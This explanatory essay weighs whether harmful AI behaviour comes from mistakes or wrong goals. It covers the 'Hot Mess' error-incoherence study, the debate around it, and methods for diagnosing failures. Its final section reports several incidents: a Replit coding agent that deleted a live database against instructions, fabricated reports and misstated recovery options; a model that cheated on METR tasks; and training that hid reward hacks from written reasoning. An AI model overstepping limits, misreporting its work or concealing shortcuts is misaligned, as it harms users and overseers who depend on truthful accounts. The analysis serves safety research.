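A lower error rate does not guarantee less total harm. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, about 185 crashes still happened. At the same rate, ten times as much driving would lead to about 1,850 injury crashes, compared with roughly 10,000 for human drivers over the same distance. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

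The amount of human supervision matters as well. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still make a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if it acted alone. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how greater use and greater autonomy can together outweigh a large improvement in accuracy:

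| | Early agents | Later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 20 million |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors that people catch in time | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 2,000 | 50,000 |

The later agents make a quarter as many errors per task, but 25 times as many errors get through. To keep the total at 2,000, their error rate would have to fall to 0.02%, a hundredth of the original. The total would grow even faster if people also trusted the later agents with more important work.

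OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers running several coding agents at once. It reports that total use is rising rapidly and that the agents are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. Whether this growth in use adds to harm depends partly on what the agents replace. If people would otherwise have done the same 20 million tasks and let more errors through, the agents have reduced harm. They have added to it if most of the tasks are new or if people used to do them more carefully.

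Most of these errors would be far less severe than the harm Shah and colleagues had in mind when they set mistakes aside, but the same arithmetic applies to rare disasters. If one task in a million causes irreparable damage, the chance of at least one disaster in a million tasks is 63%. If developers make agents four times safer but people give them 20 million tasks, the chance rises to more than 99%. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks could not show that an agent meets such a standard.

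A company might try to catch more errors by having one agent check another's work. If each agent failed on 1% of tasks and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one task in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the true rate could be much closer to one in 100.

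## Can a mistake be told apart from the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Anyone repairing a harmful AI system needs to know whether a mistake or a wrong goal caused the harm, since extra knowledge corrects mistakes but not a wrong goal. The assistant that buys apples by mistake is easy to classify because we are told what it is trying to do. With a real system, investigators have to infer the goal from its design and behaviour.

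Vanessa Kosoy applied the distinction to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a system watches a person and infers a reward function, a score the person seems to be trying to maximise. The inference depends on assumptions about how people behave. For example, a system that assumes people always do what is best for them may conclude that someone who keeps missing deadlines enjoys missing them. Kosoy asked how to classify a system whose assumptions are so poor that it infers an entirely wrong reward function. It might count as aligned, since it is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is. But she also asked where being wrong about the user ends and pursuing something unrelated begins.

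Shah answered that the system she described was not intent-aligned, although he could see the fuzziness, and that its lack of corrigibility was especially clear. His point about corrigibility suggests testing whether a system would give up a wrong guess when corrected, which matters more than how wrong the guess is. The apple-buyer will switch to oranges once H explains, because the apples were only a guess about what H wants. A system that infers a reward function once and then maximises it has no reason to change course when the user objects. If it treats the objection as new evidence about the user, the same wrong guess looks much more like a mistake.

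Kosoy also pointed out that designers could put a symbol called "true reward" into a system's model of the world, define it as whatever the user truly wants, and build the system to maximise it. Any harm the system did would then be an innocent mistake by definition. But unless the designers also built in assumptions about what the true reward is like, the system could do anything. She concluded that intent alignment depends on both the algorithm and how someone interprets it. Shah agreed, but thought that an interpretation can still provide a lot of evidence about safety, and that most cases would be fairly clear to someone with all the information.

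### A careless question to an oracle

Wei Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H. To make it more capable, developers connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. The imitation isn't very careful, and it asks a question that leads the oracle to pursue a harmful end, destroying the world. Wei Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence, or both.

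Shah at first called it a clear failure of competence, because the imitation did not want to destroy the world and did not foresee that its question would do so. Wei Dai replied that once the oracle starts its harmful work, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what H wants. He added that if safety researchers worked out in advance which questions are safe to ask, it would be very odd if their work did not count towards aligning the system. Shah explained that he had been judging only the imitation. He would not normally apply the distinction to the combined system, but if pressed he would say that the system fails on motivation, mostly because it has no single motivation.

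Christiano was more willing to judge the combination. He thought that "trying" applies as well to a system of many agents as to a single agent. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives a question that triggers harmful optimisation, and the combination is not aligned in any situation where the imitation would ask such a question. He thought it makes sense to say that a whole system is trying to do one thing if its parts have settled on an efficient compromise. An incoherent system may be trying to do many things, in which case the idea may not apply. Shah said he approximately agreed and withdrew his general claim about systems with many agents.

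On this view a system can be aligned in one situation and not in another, so Wei Dai asked when a developer could call the system itself aligned. He found the same difficulty in an idealised version of amplification, Christiano's method of splitting hard questions into easier ones. A well-meaning helper might ask for a good approximation of the user's values, and then ask which action scores highest by that approximation. Both questions sound helpful, but by asking them together the helper mistakenly makes the system maximise a slightly wrong goal.

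### Measuring consistency in the "Hot Mess" study

Researchers can at least measure whether a system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it measures consistent error. Variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, with both summed over all the questions in a set. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its errors are inconsistent. The study likens failures due mostly to bias to misalignment, and failures due mostly to variance to industrial accidents.

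The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questionnaires on safety topics such as self-preservation. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at one question about disconnection, but the researchers chose that example because it was among the most variable.

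The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was much weaker.

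Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while error-incoherence on the hardest ones stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

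Ensembling, which means averaging several answers to the same question, reduced incoherence. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If a model's error were half bias² and half variance, averaging 32 answers would lower its error-incoherence from 50% to about 3%. An agent that acts in the world can rarely use this method, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

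A model can be biased because it departs from its training objective, or because the objective departs from what its developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful error of the second kind, which is an important limitation in applying the study to Christiano's distinction. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that this error will come to dominate, because greater capability removes other sources of error but makes the model better at pursuing the faulty objective. They therefore recommend relatively more work on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.

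### Why a better model can look more incoherent

Suppose a model attempts a two-option question several times and is right with probability *p* each time. If the right answer is represented as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), a right answer has a squared error of 0 and a wrong one has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2, so the expected error is 2(1 − *p*). The model's average answer is (*p*, 1 − *p*), which gives a bias² of 2(1 − *p*)². Subtracting this from the expected error leaves a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the expected error, is therefore *p*.

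| Chance of a right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

A model that improves from 60% to 99% accuracy on a question makes a fortieth as many errors, but its error-incoherence rises. Over a set of such questions, error-incoherence is the average of *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, weighted by how often the model gets each question wrong. Like the outcome consistency measure of Rabanser and colleagues, it distinguishes steady failures from erratic ones.

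This arithmetic may explain much of the result for model size. When a larger model starts to solve, some of the time, hard questions that smaller models always got wrong, its errors on them become inconsistent. On easy questions, the larger model may have eliminated most of the occasional errors, so consistent errors make up a larger share of those that remain.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM asks why anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors would be almost entirely incoherent, but that alone does not show that it is safe. The two-option example supports this objection. If a model does its job on 99% of attempts and sabotages the other 1%, chosen at random to avoid detection, its error-incoherence is 99%, the same as if every failure were accidental. A commenter on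 the post made the related point that an expert player would look incoherent by this measure in games where the best strategy is to choose at random.

One of the study's authors replied that people would still be much better off with RobertM's hypothetical model because, unless developers had trained it towards a bad goal, any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. The author also argued that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. That is right for a system that sabotages the same task every time, but it does not cover the random saboteur or a system that behaves well until it meets a situation the researchers never tested.

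RobertM also objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of "propensity", roughly the inclination to do what people want. A broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of zero. So does a person who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or an assistant that always brings home apples because nobody has mentioned oranges. The author accepted the point about the broken model but found the contrast with propensity confusing, since a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave in a particular way. That is true, but Christiano's distinction depends on what causes the tendency, which error-incoherence does not measure.

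RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. The author who replied counted three settings, two of which linked greater intelligence to greater incoherence. One of those two was a survey in which 15 people helped to list or rank animals, organisations, people and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by how well a single goal explained their behaviour, which is a different property from variation between repeated attempts. The survey therefore adds little to the other results.

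The critics did change how the study presents its findings. Another author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused much confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The team had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single attempt are related. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

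The finding about longer reasoning holds up better. One commenter thought it was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But in the two-option example, more mistakes on a question lower its error-incoherence, so something else must explain the rise. Another critic suggested that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one. Suppose a question has four options and a model is right 40% of the time. If its short attempts put the other 60% on a single wrong answer, error-incoherence is 40%. If its long attempts spread that 60% evenly over three wrong answers, error-incoherence is 60%, with no change in accuracy. The wider spread could come from the questions rather than the model's aims.

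There is still a reason to give the study some weight. Another commenter argued that a system that plans well but has the wrong goal should find the best way to pursue that goal, so its failures should usually look alike. Scattered failures are therefore evidence that a system is not of this kind, although the commenter thought an accurate summary would call the evidence extremely weak.

### A lost database, inflated results and silent shortcuts

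In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. Dhaka Stream reported that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin said the agent then tried to cover up what it had done by fabricating reports and user data. The agent also told him that he could not recover the data, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a way to roll back database changes, and Replit's chief executive said that the company had backups.

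Hägele and colleagues cite Nolan's (2025) news report of this incident, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, as an example of a failure that seems random and serves no coherent goal. One incident cannot establish that the failure really was of this kind. The agent's statement that it "panicked" does not establish it either, because a model can produce a plausible human excuse whatever caused its behaviour.

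Engineers could learn more by restoring the agent's situation just before the deletion and rerunning it many times. A LessWrong response to the "Hot Mess" study suggests two changes to try. First, engineers could repeat the relevant instruction right before the dangerous step. If the agent then leaves the database alone, it had probably lost track of the instruction during a long session. If it deletes the database despite the reminder, a misunderstanding becomes a less likely explanation. Second, they could give the agent an easy way to ask for more information. If it asks and then stops, its original mistake was failing to check.

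The false statements need a separate investigation, because an agent that deleted data by mistake could still deliberately cover it up. If the agent had never read Replit's documentation, it may have been sincerely wrong about the backups. Fabricated reports are more incriminating if the logs show that the agent had the true results when it wrote the false ones.

Exaggerated research results would be harder to classify. Suppose a model runs experiments on new training methods and keeps overstating the results in its write-ups. It may lack the judgement to interpret its own experiments, or training may have taught it to write whatever impresses a grader. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes open-ended research from the easily checked tasks where agents do make progress. Poor judgement would be less surprising in open-ended research than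 on those tasks.

Errors that all make a result look better suggest a wrong goal, since simple misreadings should sometimes make it look worse. This evidence is not conclusive, because human researchers also exaggerate results they sincerely believe. A better test would be to show the model the same data and write-up under another researcher's name and ask for a review. If it spots the exaggeration there, it was competent enough to avoid it in its own work. Researchers could also tell the model that nobody will grade its report and see whether its claims become more modest.

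How evaluators classify a failure can also change how competent a model appears. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Counting those attempts as failures gave a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If stating the rules clearly stops the cheating, the model may have misunderstood what was allowed, but if it cheats anyway, a misunderstanding no longer explains its behavior.

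Training can remove a model's written acknowledgement that it is taking a shortcut without removing the shortcut. This weakens what would seem to be the most direct evidence, the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

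If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking had decreased when it had increased.

A model that does not mention taking a shortcut may not be concealing it. It could take the shortcut out of habit, because training rewarded it, without representing it as a shortcut. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind used, misalignment requires the model to know that it is acting against its developer's intent. To establish that, researchers would need evidence that does not depend on what the model says about its own solution. They could check whether it recognises the same shortcut in another model's work, and whether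 it stops taking the shortcut only when it has reason to think someone will inspect the solution.
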